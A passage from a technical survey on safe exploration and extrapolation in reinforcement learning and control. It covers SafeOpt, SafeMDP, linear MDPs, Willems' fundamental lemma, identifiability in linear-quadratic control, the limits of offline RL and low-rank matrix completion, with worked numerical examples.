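4. Within the safe set, find the possible *maximizers*, whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end. Also find the possible *expanders*, for which u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set. A good enough result at an expander would certify something new.
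5. Measure whichever maximizer or expander has the widest interval, and return to step 2.

The agent uses lower bounds to decide where it may go and upper bounds to decide where it is worth going. A pessimistic agent gets stuck because it uses lower bounds for both decisions.

Searching for expanders matters even among safe methods. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that always picks the certified option with the highest upper bound. The variant did worse on average across 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. It sometimes did not sample options at the edge of the safe set whose values were barely above the threshold, even though sampling them was necessary to certify better options.

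If the intervals are valid and L is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and, after a finite number of measurements, finds an option whose value is within ε of the best it can reach. An option is reachable if the agent can get to it by repeated safe steps while knowing each value only to within ε. In the running example with ε = 0.1, a true mirror would stop the agent just short of x = 1.9 instead of 2.

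Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt first recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB, introduced in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), picks the option with the highest upper bound regardless of safety, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

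These results support the search strategy more than the guarantee. The original formula sets β² to 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ) after t measurements, with B now limiting the squared norm. With γ = 10, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is nearly 1,000, and an agent with intervals that wide would hardly move. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) infer that the experiments used a smaller, heuristic value of β. Because setting B too low can lead to unsafe choices, they also propose LoSBO, a version whose safety does not depend on B.

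### Being able to return

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a robot has to travel from one state to another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the method to an agent that moves between states in a known, deterministic way and doesn't know which states are safe. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the state's value is certified to be above the threshold, the agent can reach it from the current safe set, and the agent can return to that set through certified states.

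To check the last condition, the algorithm starts with the old safe set and repeatedly adds every certified state from which some action leads into the set, until there are no more to add. Even a state with an excellent value stays off limits if every path from it back to the old safe set passes through an uncertified state.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the threshold at 25°. The patch contained a crater that the rover could drive into but not out of. SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that kept the return condition but ignored the slope limit treated every state as reachable, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe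 move.

The comparison is good evidence that an agent needs both conditions. It is less informative about the guarantee, because the researchers tuned the kernel settings and used a multiplier of about 1.4, far smaller than their theorem requires.

### When the agent does not know the dynamics

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) dropped that assumption for systems with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step as the system settles towards a resting point. The agent can certify a region as safe if it can show that this quantity falls throughout the region under every plausible model.

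Later methods do not need resets to a starting state. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, keep a set of all dynamics that lie within Gaussian process intervals. The agent carries out a plan only if, under every one of these models, the plan respects the constraints and ends in a known safe set. Under at least one model, the plan must also pass through a state where the predictions are still uncertain. The agent then either gets a measurement at that state or, if the system departs from that model by more than noise would explain, discovers an error in the model somewhere along the way. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this process learns enough for near-optimal control in finite time without violating the constraints. The agent does not have to return to the safe set between measurements, as long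 as it always has a plan for doing so.

Randomness makes the return condition harder to meet, because a rover may skid into a state it didn't choose. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extend SafeMDP to such cases. They assume that the agent knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and they demonstrate the method on a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) assume less in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, where the agent learns the dynamics, the probability of staying safe and the probability of being able to reset. It then tries the most uncertain control for which the lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a linear model and applies a Gaussian process only to the model's errors. It reports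 no safety violations on a system of three connected tanks, but the method has not yet been run on hardware.

All these methods still need a starting region that someone has certified in advance, and an assumption about smoothness that holds beyond it.

### Safe regions that the agent cannot reach

Small steps don't help if an unsafe region lies in the way. Suppose the mirror is correct up to x = 2.1, where f is −0.1, and f then climbs with slope 2 to 5.7 at x = 5. This function satisfies L = 2, but the agent never passes x = 2 and never learns about the much better values beyond the dip. Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same information can certify a point outside the reachable set. Prajapat and colleagues face the same limit with policies. The agent can't discover a safe policy if every gradual change from a known safe policy to that one passes through unsafe policies.

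*GoSafe* (2021) avoids this limitation for some physical systems. Its agent tries controllers it has not certified as safe, monitors the system's state, and switches to a safe backup controller when the state reaches the boundary of the known safe set. This works if trouble develops gradually and the backup can still prevent it. It doesn't work for testing drug doses, because the test can't be stopped at a boundary once a patient has swallowed the drug.

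Irreversible steps create a similar problem. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor that may be resettable only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. An agent that only enters states it can return from will never learn what happens after those phases, even if the result is what its designers want.

Sometimes the environment presents only situations far from the familiar ones, so the agent cannot take small steps. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that receives a situation x in each round and either acts or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and yields no information. The paper compares two reward functions for acting, 1 and 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from familiar situations. Both functions give the same reward at distance zero and satisfy the same Lipschitz constant. Suppose L = 2 and the agent faces 100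 rounds, all at distance 100. If it acts even once and the second function is true, it loses 199. If it always abstains and the first is true, it forgoes 100. No algorithm can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When situations come from a fixed distribution, the paper's algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar ones, and its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

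A human mentor can supply the missing information. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks for help when a state is unlike those it knows, and otherwise applies the mentor's advice from similar states. For example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre spot probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, advice about one could be wrong for the other.

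### Agents that decline a certified step

Certifying that a step is safe doesn't give the agent a reason to take it. If f(x) is also the reward, a pessimistic agent stays at x = 1 even though the step to x = 1.5 is safe, because it acts as if the safety threshold h were its current reward, f(1) = 1. The permitted distance (f(1) − h) / L is then zero.

Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves exploration to its mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward in that draw exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. They guarantee that the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor or better. If the mentor never leaves x = 1, the guarantee does not require the agent to find anything better than 1.

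SafeOpt avoids the problem by making expansion a goal in its own right. An agent could also have a reason to explore if it judged actions by minimax regret instead of by their worst case. With L = 2, f(1.5) lies between 0 and 2. Over 100 rounds, an agent that stays at x = 1 might lose 100 compared with moving to x = 1.5, while an agent that tries x = 1.5 once and comes back loses at most 1.

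## Linear dynamics: covering directions instead of states

All the methods based on smoothness need visited states close to the ones they predict. An agent that assumes linearity can predict much further from the states it has visited, as with the line in the running example. Control theorists and reinforcement-learning theorists have extended this idea to whole environments. If the dynamics are linear in known features, the data need to cover only the directions in which the features vary, and the agent can leave most states unvisited.

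### The linear MDP

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, work with a Markov decision process in which every state-action pair (s, a) comes with a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a). The process is a *linear MDP* if

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ μ(s′) and R(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ θ

for some vector θ and some vectors μ(s′), one for each possible next state. The agent knows φ but not θ or μ.

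The definition is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and add up to 1. The environment then has d basic responses, and a pair's features give the proportions of each. A pair with features (0.3, 0.7) leads to the first response 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time. An agent that has learned both responses from other pairs can predict the outcome of this one without trying it.

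Any finite environment is a linear MDP if each state-action pair gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the rest. But d is then the number of pairs, and nothing the agent learns about one pair transfers to another. The linear assumption is useful only if d is small, and someone must then choose the right features for the assumption to hold.

Linear dynamics also make long-run values linear. Let V(s′) be the total reward that some policy earns from s′ onwards. The value of taking action a in state s and then following that policy is

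Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ θ + Σ φ(s, a)ᵀ μ(s′) V(s′) = φ(s, a)ᵀ w, where w = θ + Σ μ(s′) V(s′)

and the sums run over next states s′. This works for any V, however irregular, so the agent can evaluate a policy by estimating d weights at each step instead of a value for every state.

### The width at an unvisited pair

With noisy data the agent cannot find w exactly. It computes a least-squares estimate ŵ and the matrix

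Λ = Σ φᵢ φᵢᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over its visits and λ is a small positive number that keeps Λ invertible. Its consistent set is an ellipsoid around ŵ:

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w − ŵ) ≤ β²

The number β depends on the noise, the chosen confidence level, and how large w could be. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many visits, because Λ is large there.

At a pair with features φ, a weight vector w in this set gives a prediction that differs from the estimate by φᵀ(w − ŵ). This is the product of Λ^(−1/2) φ and Λ^(1/2) (w − ŵ), and the second of those vectors has length at most β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so

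|φᵀ(w − ŵ)| ≤ β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Some w in the ellipsoid reaches this limit, so the agent's interval is the estimate plus or minus β times the square root. Its width is 2β times the square root.

The square root measures how well the data cover the direction φ. Its values for two features, ignoring λ, are:

| Visits | Factor at (1, 1) | Factor at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to (1, 0) and 100 to (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
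| 100 to (1, 0) and 4 to (0, 1) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 to (1, 0) only | no limit | no limit |
| 200 to (1, 1) only | 0.07 | no limit |

In the first row the agent has never seen (1, 1), but φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, and its square root is 0.14. Jin and colleagues interpret the inverse, 1/0.02 = 50, as the effective number of samples in that direction, so the agent knows as much about (1, 1) as if it had visited it 50 times. In the third row the data contain no information about the second feature, and only a prior limit on the size of w keeps the interval finite. In the last row both features are present in every observation, but always in the same proportion, so the agent cannot tell how much each contributes.

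The running example fits this scheme with features (1, x). Suppose the agent takes 50 noisy measurements at x = 0 and 50 at x = 1. The factor is then 0.10 at x = 0.5, 0.32 at x = 2 and 1.90 at x = 10. Four times as much data would halve all three. By contrast, the Lipschitz interval for f(2) with L = 2 is always at least 4 wide, however often the agent measures f on [0, 1].

An agent can use the width to seek out poorly covered directions or to avoid them. Jin and colleagues' algorithm seeks them out by adding β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) to its value estimates. Over T steps, in episodes of H steps, its total shortfall from the best policy is on the order of √(d³H³T), with no dependence on the number of states or actions. If the dynamics are only approximately linear, it incurs an extra loss proportional to the departure from linearity. A pessimistic agent avoids poorly covered directions by subtracting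 the same term from its value estimates.

### Measuring coverage by direction

The coverage coefficient C_π is infinite as soon as a policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data. Under linear dynamics this is too strict. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use the *relative condition number*

max over v of (vᵀ E_π[φφᵀ] v) / (vᵀ E_D[φφᵀ] v)

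where E_π averages over the pairs that policy π visits and E_D over the pairs in the data. For each direction v, the ratio compares how strongly π's features extend in that direction with how strongly the data do.

Suppose half the data have features (1, 0), half have features (0, 1), and π spends all its time at an unseen pair with features (1, 1). C_π is infinite, but the relative condition number is only 4. It rises to about 101 if (0, 1) makes up 1% of the data. If (0, 1) never occurs, the number is infinite for π but still finite for a policy that visits only pairs whose features are multiples of (1, 0), even if thousands of the states it visits are not in the data.

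Uehara and Sun's agent keeps every model of the dynamics that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. With n observations, it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover. The bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and, in the linear case, grows with the square root of the relative condition number, so raising that number from 4 to 101 makes the bound about five times looser. The guarantee extends to low-rank environments, where the agent does not know the features in advance.

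### Willems' fundamental lemma

Engineers can predict a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with n state variables and m inputs, without estimating any weights. They use the fundamental lemma, proved by Jan Willems and colleagues, which concerns how varied the inputs are. The successive windows of length k in an input sequence form the columns of a matrix. The sequence is *persistently exciting* of order k if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no fixed linear equation holds among every k successive inputs.

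van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues (2020), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, give an elementary proof. If the inputs can steer the state anywhere (the system is *controllable*) and are persistently exciting of order n + L, then every possible trajectory of length L is a weighted sum of length-L windows from the one the agent recorded.

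Take the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5u(t), and suppose the agent doesn't know the two coefficients. Starting from x = 0, it applies the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and records the states 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.45. The record contains these two steps:

- With input 1, the state goes from 0 to 0.5.
- With input 0, the state goes from 0.5 to 0.45.

To predict the next state from x = 10 with input 2, the agent adds 2 times the first step to 20 times the second. The starting states then add up to 10 and the inputs to 2, so the predicted next state is 2 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.45 = 10. This matches the true next state, 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 10. The agent makes this prediction without having visited any state above 0.5 or worked out either coefficient.

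The recording has to last at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 steps. For a system with n = 10 state variables and m = 2 inputs, 89 steps can be enough to determine every trajectory of length L = 20. van Waarde and colleagues also show that several short recordings can replace a long one, which helps if the system is unstable and its state would diverge during a long experiment. In one of their examples, three intact fragments of a 20-step recording with gaps, totaling 17 steps, are enough to recover a system with two state variables.

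In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) prove that no condition weaker than persistent excitation of order n + L works for all controllable systems, though less varied inputs may be enough for a particular system. For any input sequence that fails this condition, they construct a controllable system and a starting state for which the recorded data leave some trajectories undetermined. An agent that doesn't know which system it is controlling can safely use less varied inputs only if it adapts them to the outputs it observes.

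The lemma also has conditions that real systems may not meet. When the inputs cannot steer the whole state, the recording determines only trajectories that start in a certain subspace (*On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control*, 2021). The result is exact only without noise (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control*, 2020). With noise, inputs that barely satisfy the condition give poor predictions, so *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) replaces the yes-or-no test of independence with a measure of how strongly the inputs excite each direction. The matrix Λ plays the same role in a linear MDP.

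### How a fixed policy hides a direction

An agent that always chooses its input by the same linear rule cannot identify the dynamics from its own data. Suppose x′ = ax + bu, where a and b are unknown, and the agent always applies u = −0.4x. The next state is then (a − 0.4b)x, which is 0.7x both when a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and when a = 1.1 and b = 1.0. No amount of data collected under this rule can distinguish the two systems, but if the agent applied u = 1 at x = 1, the next state would be 1.4 in the first and 2.1 in the second.

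Any b fits the data if a = 0.7 + 0.4b, so the prediction for u = 1 at x = 1, which is 0.7 + 1.4b, can be any number. The features here are (x, u), and every observation lies along the direction (1, −0.4), just as every observation in the last row of the table lies along (1, 1). Random disturbances to the state don't add a second direction, because u is always −0.4x.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) state in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that, under the rule u = Kx, the systems (A, B) and (A − ΔK, B + Δ) look identical for every matrix Δ. The example is the case K = −0.4 and Δ = 0.5. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) notes that this happens under any rule of the form u = Kx, optimal or not.

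A pessimistic agent, which judges rules by their worst case, has no reason to break the pattern. Suppose each step costs x² + 2.36u² and random disturbances have variance 1. The best rule for the system (0.9, 0.5) is then u = −0.4x, with an average cost of about 2.70. The best rule for (1.1, 1.0) is about u = −0.56x, with an average cost of 2.46. If (1.1, 1.0) is the true system, using −0.4 raises the average cost by about 10%. But −0.4 costs 2.70 under both systems, while −0.56 would cost 2.83 under (0.9, 0.5). The agent therefore keeps −0.4, and its data never rule out (0.9, 0.5). It is in a self-confirming trap even though the environment is linear and the agent knows it.

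The agent can estimate b by adding small random variation to u. If it applies u = −0.4x + η, where η is random, then x′ = 0.7x + bη plus the disturbance, so b determines how much the next state changes with η. Without disturbances, one nudge of η = 0.1 at x = 1 would be enough, since the next state would be 0.75 if b = 0.5 and 0.80 if b = 1.0. With disturbances of variance 1 and nudges with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error in b after T steps is about 10/√T, which is 0.25 after 1,600 steps and 0.1 after 10,000.

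The nudges also add loss, in proportion to Tσ² over T steps if they have variance σ². The squared error in b is proportional to 1/(Tσ²), and so is the loss per step from acting on the estimate, which adds up to a total proportional to 1/σ². Setting σ² = 1/√T balances the two losses at about √T each. Simchowitz and Foster prove that cleverer exploration can't improve on this rate in general. For every sufficiently non-degenerate system and every algorithm, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm loses on the order of √T. Some researchers had conjectured that the loss could be made logarithmic in T, which for a million steps would mean about 14 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

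Some hidden directions are harmless, however. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, considers systems close to a known one and asks whether those that look the same under the known system's optimal rule also share that rule. If they do, an agent can keep its loss logarithmic in T or better; otherwise, a loss of order √T is unavoidable. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show how the answer depends on the cost function. When it doesn't penalize inputs, the best rule for x′ = ax + bu is u = −(a/b)x, which cancels the state entirely. For (a, b) = (0.9, 0.5), that is u = −1.8x. Data collected under this rule fit every system with a = 1.8b, such as (1.8, 1.0). All of these systems have the same best rule, so the agent loses nothing by never learning a or b.

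That holds only while the objective stays the same. If the objective later changes to minimizing the sum of x² + u² over time, the best rule becomes about −0.62x for (0.9, 0.5) and −1.40x for (1.8, 1.0), and the agent cannot determine from its old data which to use. The same issue arises in nonlinear systems. For dynamics that depend nonlinearly on an unknown parameter, *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) obtains logarithmic loss provided that the optimal policy itself generates data that identify the parameter.

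### The eluder dimension of different classes

Without noise, one input that departs from u = −0.4x reveals the hidden direction. The eluder dimension measures how many inputs like this an agent may need for any class of functions. For a given tolerance ε, a new point is *independent* of the earlier ones if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier points (their squared differences add up to at most ε²) but differ by more than ε at the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of ε or more.

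If two linear functions agree exactly at some points, they also agree at any point whose features are a weighted sum of the features at those points. A sequence of independent points can therefore have at most d members, where d is the number of features, including any constant term. This limit is 2 for a line and 9 for a linear function of eight variables with a constant term. Allowing a small tolerance ε raises it only to the order of d · log(1/ε).

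Lipschitz functions allow far more independent points. Two functions that agree at every earlier point can differ by 2Lr at a new point whose nearest earlier point is r away, because one can rise by Lr while the other falls by Lr. So the new point is independent whenever r exceeds ε/(2L). With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.025, and the interval from 0 to 1 has room for about 40 independent points. With eight variables, and distance measured by the largest difference in any one variable, the number is about 40⁸, or 6.6 trillion.

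Neural networks can be just as bad, even with a single ReLU neuron. Its output can be zero everywhere except in a small cap around one direction. An agent that tries other directions sees only zeros, and the number of separate caps that fit on a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension. A pre-trained network can still supply the features for a linear model, but the model's small dimension helps only if those features are right.

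A small eluder dimension helps an agent that seeks out wide intervals, because it soon runs out of them, but doesn't help an agent that avoids them. For example, the system x′ = ax + bu has two unknowns, a and b, but the agent with u = −0.4x only observes (x, u) pairs along one direction, so it can't determine both.

### Why linear values are not enough

Many practical algorithms estimate the value function Q directly and never model the dynamics. Assuming only that Q is linear in known features would be convenient for these algorithms. Linear dynamics imply this, but not the reverse, and the difference matters a great deal.

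Consider two states and a discount factor of 0.9. State A pays nothing and leads to B. State B pays an unknown reward r and leads back to itself, so its value is 10r, and the value of A is 9r. With a single feature, equal to 0.9 at A and 1 at B, the value function is exactly linear with weight w = 10r. Suppose all the data come from A. They cover the only feature direction there is. But the agent never observes values, only rewards and next states, and the equation these give it is

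0.9w = 0 + 0.9 · w

which is true for every w. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier proof that infinite data can fail in this way in environments with only two states.

When episodes have a fixed length H, the agent can eventually learn a policy's value, but the data needed can grow exponentially with H. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value function of every policy is linear in d features and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. They prove that estimating a policy's value can still require on the order of (d/2)^H observations, which is ten billion for 20 features and 10 steps. Their examples need only two actions and a number of states proportional to d · H. With H = 1, ordinary least squares works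 well under the same assumptions.

The growth comes from errors multiplying at each step. Suppose the agent has estimated the weights of k features, each with the same error δ. At a pair with features (1, …, 1)/√k, the prediction adds up k errors of δ/√k, for a total of √k · δ. If k pairs at the previous step all lead to this one, the prediction at each has this larger error, and combining them in a similar way multiplies it by √k again. Over H steps the error grows by a factor of k^(H/2). Since errors shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, the agent needs k^H times as much data to offset this growth. With k = d/2, this matches Wang, Foster and Kakade's bound.

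Neither example can occur in a linear MDP, because the next-state probabilities must add up to 1 for every state-action pair. If they add up to 1 at each of the k basic pairs, linearity would make them add up to √k at the combined pair. In the two-state example, they would have to add up to 1 at B and 0.9 at A.

Foster and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the data cover every state a policy reaches, rather than only every feature direction. In their construction, the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the agent has only two candidate value functions to choose between, one of which is correct for every policy. The two candidates can serve as two features, so the value function is linear here as well. Any algorithm still needs a number of observations that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, because the data include states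 that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations that the agent cannot untangle. If the data must come from actual policies, the number of observations needed is still either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

The usual remedy is a stronger assumption called *Bellman completeness*. Jiang and Xie stress that a class of functions containing the true value function is often not enough for learning it. Algorithms such as fitted Q iteration repeatedly take a candidate function f, compute the immediate reward plus the discounted value that f assigns to the next state, and fit a new function to the result. Completeness requires the class to contain the exact result of this step for every candidate f. In a linear MDP it holds automatically, because the formula for w above works for any V. Elsewhere the assumption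 is awkward because adding even one function to the class can destroy completeness, although it never makes the class less likely to contain the true value function.

Even completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, February 2026) shows this with a class of four functions that is complete and contains Q*, the value function of the best policy. The agent first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better one leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a state where a final action that appears in the data gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a state where that same final action gives 0 and, of two actions that the data never include, one gives 1 and the other −2. Both states have the same optimal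 value, so knowing that value does not help the agent tell which first action leads where. If it guesses, it loses about 0.5 on average.

To do better, the agent must either detect Δ in the rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² observations, or see the same intermediate state in two kinds of record, which takes about as many observations as the square root of the number of states. With Δ = 0.01 and enough states, avoiding a loss of 0.5 takes on the order of 10,000 observations. In simpler problems, an agent that cannot detect a difference of 0.01 loses only about 0.01.

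Liu and colleagues also identify extra conditions that, combined with completeness, make learning feasible, such as a clear gap between the best action and the second best, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Uehara and Sun's agent needs no such condition because it chooses among models of the dynamics, but the amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The February example has a separate model for every way of dividing the intermediate states into two groups, so this logarithm is proportional to the number of states.

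## Low-rank and additive structure: predicting unseen combinations

An agent that assumes linear dynamics must be given the right features. It can instead assume only that a few such features exist and try to learn them. Suppose a table of action values has a row for each state and a column for each action, and a few hidden factors generate all the entries. The agent can then predict the value of a state-action pair it has never tried by combining what it learned from other actions in that state with what it learned from that action in other states.

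### A table with one missing entry

The *rank* of a table M is the smallest number d for which

M(s, a) = u₁(s) · w₁(a) + … + u_d(s) · w_d(a)

for some numbers uᵢ(s) that depend only on the state and wᵢ(a) that depend only on the action. A table with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, then 9,975 numbers are enough to determine it. *Matrix completion* means using the observed entries and an assumption of low rank to fill in the missing ones.

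Suppose the agent has tried both actions in state 1 but only one in state 2:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 4 |
| State 2 | 3 | ? |

If the table has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other. Action 2 is worth twice as much as action 1 in state 1, so it must be worth twice as much in state 2, and the missing entry is 6. In an additive model, M(s, a) = u(s) + w(a), the difference between the actions is constant across states, instead of the ratio. Action 2 is then worth 2 more than action 1 in both states, so the missing entry is 5.

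Both models fit the three observations exactly, and both give a width of zero. Every additive table has rank at most 2, but assuming rank at most 2 doesn't constrain the fourth entry, because every 2-by-2 table meets that condition.

The same action is best in state 2 under both models, but the best action can differ in other states. If action 1 is worth −3 in a third state, the rank-one model predicts −6 for action 2 and the additive model predicts −1, so action 2 is better than action 1 only under the additive model.

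Both predictions for state 2 exceed the 3 that the agent already gets there, so a pessimistic agent would try action 2. If 3 were the best value the agent had seen, a Lipschitz bound could never have led it to do so.

### When completion fails

In the rank-one case, the missing entry is 3 × 4 / 2. The denominator, called the *pivot*, is the value of the pair that shares neither its state nor its action with the missing pair. If the pivot and the entry below it are both 0, any value in the missing cell gives a table of rank one. A pivot near zero magnifies errors. With a pivot of 0.1 and other entries of 0.2 and 0.15, the prediction is 0.3, but an error of 0.05 in the pivot can move it to 0.2 or 0.6. The additive model doesn't divide, so an error of 0.05 in one entry changes the prediction by only 0.05.

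Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study the general version, in which each of the four cells is a block of many entries and one block is missing. The block in the pivot's position must have the same rank as the complete table. Otherwise, some factor that matters in the missing block may be undetectable where the agent needs to measure it.

Completion also fails for an action the agent has never taken in any state. Its column is empty, so no observation constrains w(a). An additive model has the same problem.

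Finally, the observations may split into unconnected blocks. Suppose the agent has seen only a value of 2 for action 1 in state 1 and a value of 4 for action 2 in state 2. In a rank-one model, the two missing entries must multiply to 8, so they could be 2 and 4, or 0.01 and 800. In an additive model, they need only add up to 6. In either model, observing one missing entry would determine the other.

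An agent that always takes the same action in a given state creates this problem. Each state then has an observation in only one column, so each action the agent uses forms a separate block. If the observed values are nonzero, neither model limits the value of any individual pair the agent hasn't tried. To connect two actions, the agent has to try both in at least one state. A pessimistic agent may have no reason to do so, even though a single trial could let it predict a whole column.

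### Evaluating policies that the data do not cover

Xi, Yu and Chen (2023), in *Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure*, extend completion to decisions over many steps. They assume that the reward table has low rank and that the transition probabilities are a sum of a few terms uᵢ(s′, s) · wᵢ(a). (They also allow terms that separate the current state from the action and next state.) If V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, then

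Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σᵢ wᵢ(a) · [Σ uᵢ(s′, s) V(s′)]

where the inner sum runs over next states. Each term multiplies a number that depends on the action by one that depends on the state, so the table of Q has low rank for any V.

Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it computes Q for the pairs in the data, fills in the rest of the table by matrix completion, and uses the completed table to compute the values one step earlier.

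Xi and colleagues replace the usual coverage coefficient with the *operator discrepancy*

Dis(p, q) = min over g of ‖g − q‖

Here q is the table of how often the new policy visits each pair, p is the same table for the data, and g is any distribution over the pairs that occur in the data. The operator norm ‖·‖ is the greatest length a matrix can give a vector of length 1. It tends to be small when the differences between g and q are spread over the table without a pattern, because they largely cancel when the agent averages over a low-rank table. Unlike the coefficient, the discrepancy is always finite, and it is zero if the data include every pair the new policy visits.

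With unlimited data from H-step episodes, S states, A actions and a Q table of rank at most d, the error in the new policy's value is at most

2H · √(dSA) · Σₜ Dis(pₜ, qₜ)

With K recorded episodes, the discrepancy is calculated from actual visit frequencies, and sampling adds an error of order H² · √(d(S + A)/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, S + A is 2,000, while the table has a million entries.

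Xi and colleagues test the bound on worked examples, not in experiments. In the main example, there are n states and n actions, and the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. The old and new policies each choose at random from their own list of m actions, and the two lists may hardly overlap. The error still shrinks in proportion to √(d log(nH)/m).

That improves on an infinite coefficient, but the tables have to be very large. With rank 2 and an acceptable error of 10% of the maximum total reward, the formula requires lists of about 1,800 actions when there are 10,000 actions and one step, if we ignore its unspecified constant. With a million actions and ten steps, it requires lists of about 320,000.

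The bound is also much weaker than exact completion on small tables. Suppose an episode lasts one step and is equally likely to start in either state of the 2-by-2 table, and the new policy takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. The discrepancy is 0.5, so the bound on the error is at least 2, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The algorithm wouldn't recover the 6 either. Rank is hard to minimize directly, so the algorithm minimizes a substitute called the max norm. In the 2-by-2 table, every completion with the smallest max norm fills in the missing entry with a value between about −0.8 and 3.8. The guarantee is about averages over many pairs, so it doesn't apply to the single pair an agent is considering.

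Xi and colleagues also choose the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose discrepancy from the data is small enough. The version of this limit that they can check in practice becomes stricter by a factor of √(dS²A) for each step before the last. With rank d = 2, S = 10 states and A = 10 actions, the factor is about 45 per step, so the policy can hardly depart from the one that produced the data early in an episode.

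### Additive models and interaction rank

With more than two variables, the additive assumption becomes

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)

where each function can have any shape. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that such models can extrapolate to new combinations under two conditions. The distribution of each variable on its own must not change much, though the variables may combine in very different ways. The covariance matrix of the features must also be well-conditioned, which means that no combination of features varies far less than the others.

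To see why the second condition matters, suppose two variables each have variance 1 and their correlation in the data is 0.99. A model that adds x₁ to the true f₁ and subtracts x₂ from the true f₂ has an error of x₁ − x₂, whose mean square is 0.02. If the variables become independent, the mean squared error rises to 2, even though each variable has the same distribution as before.

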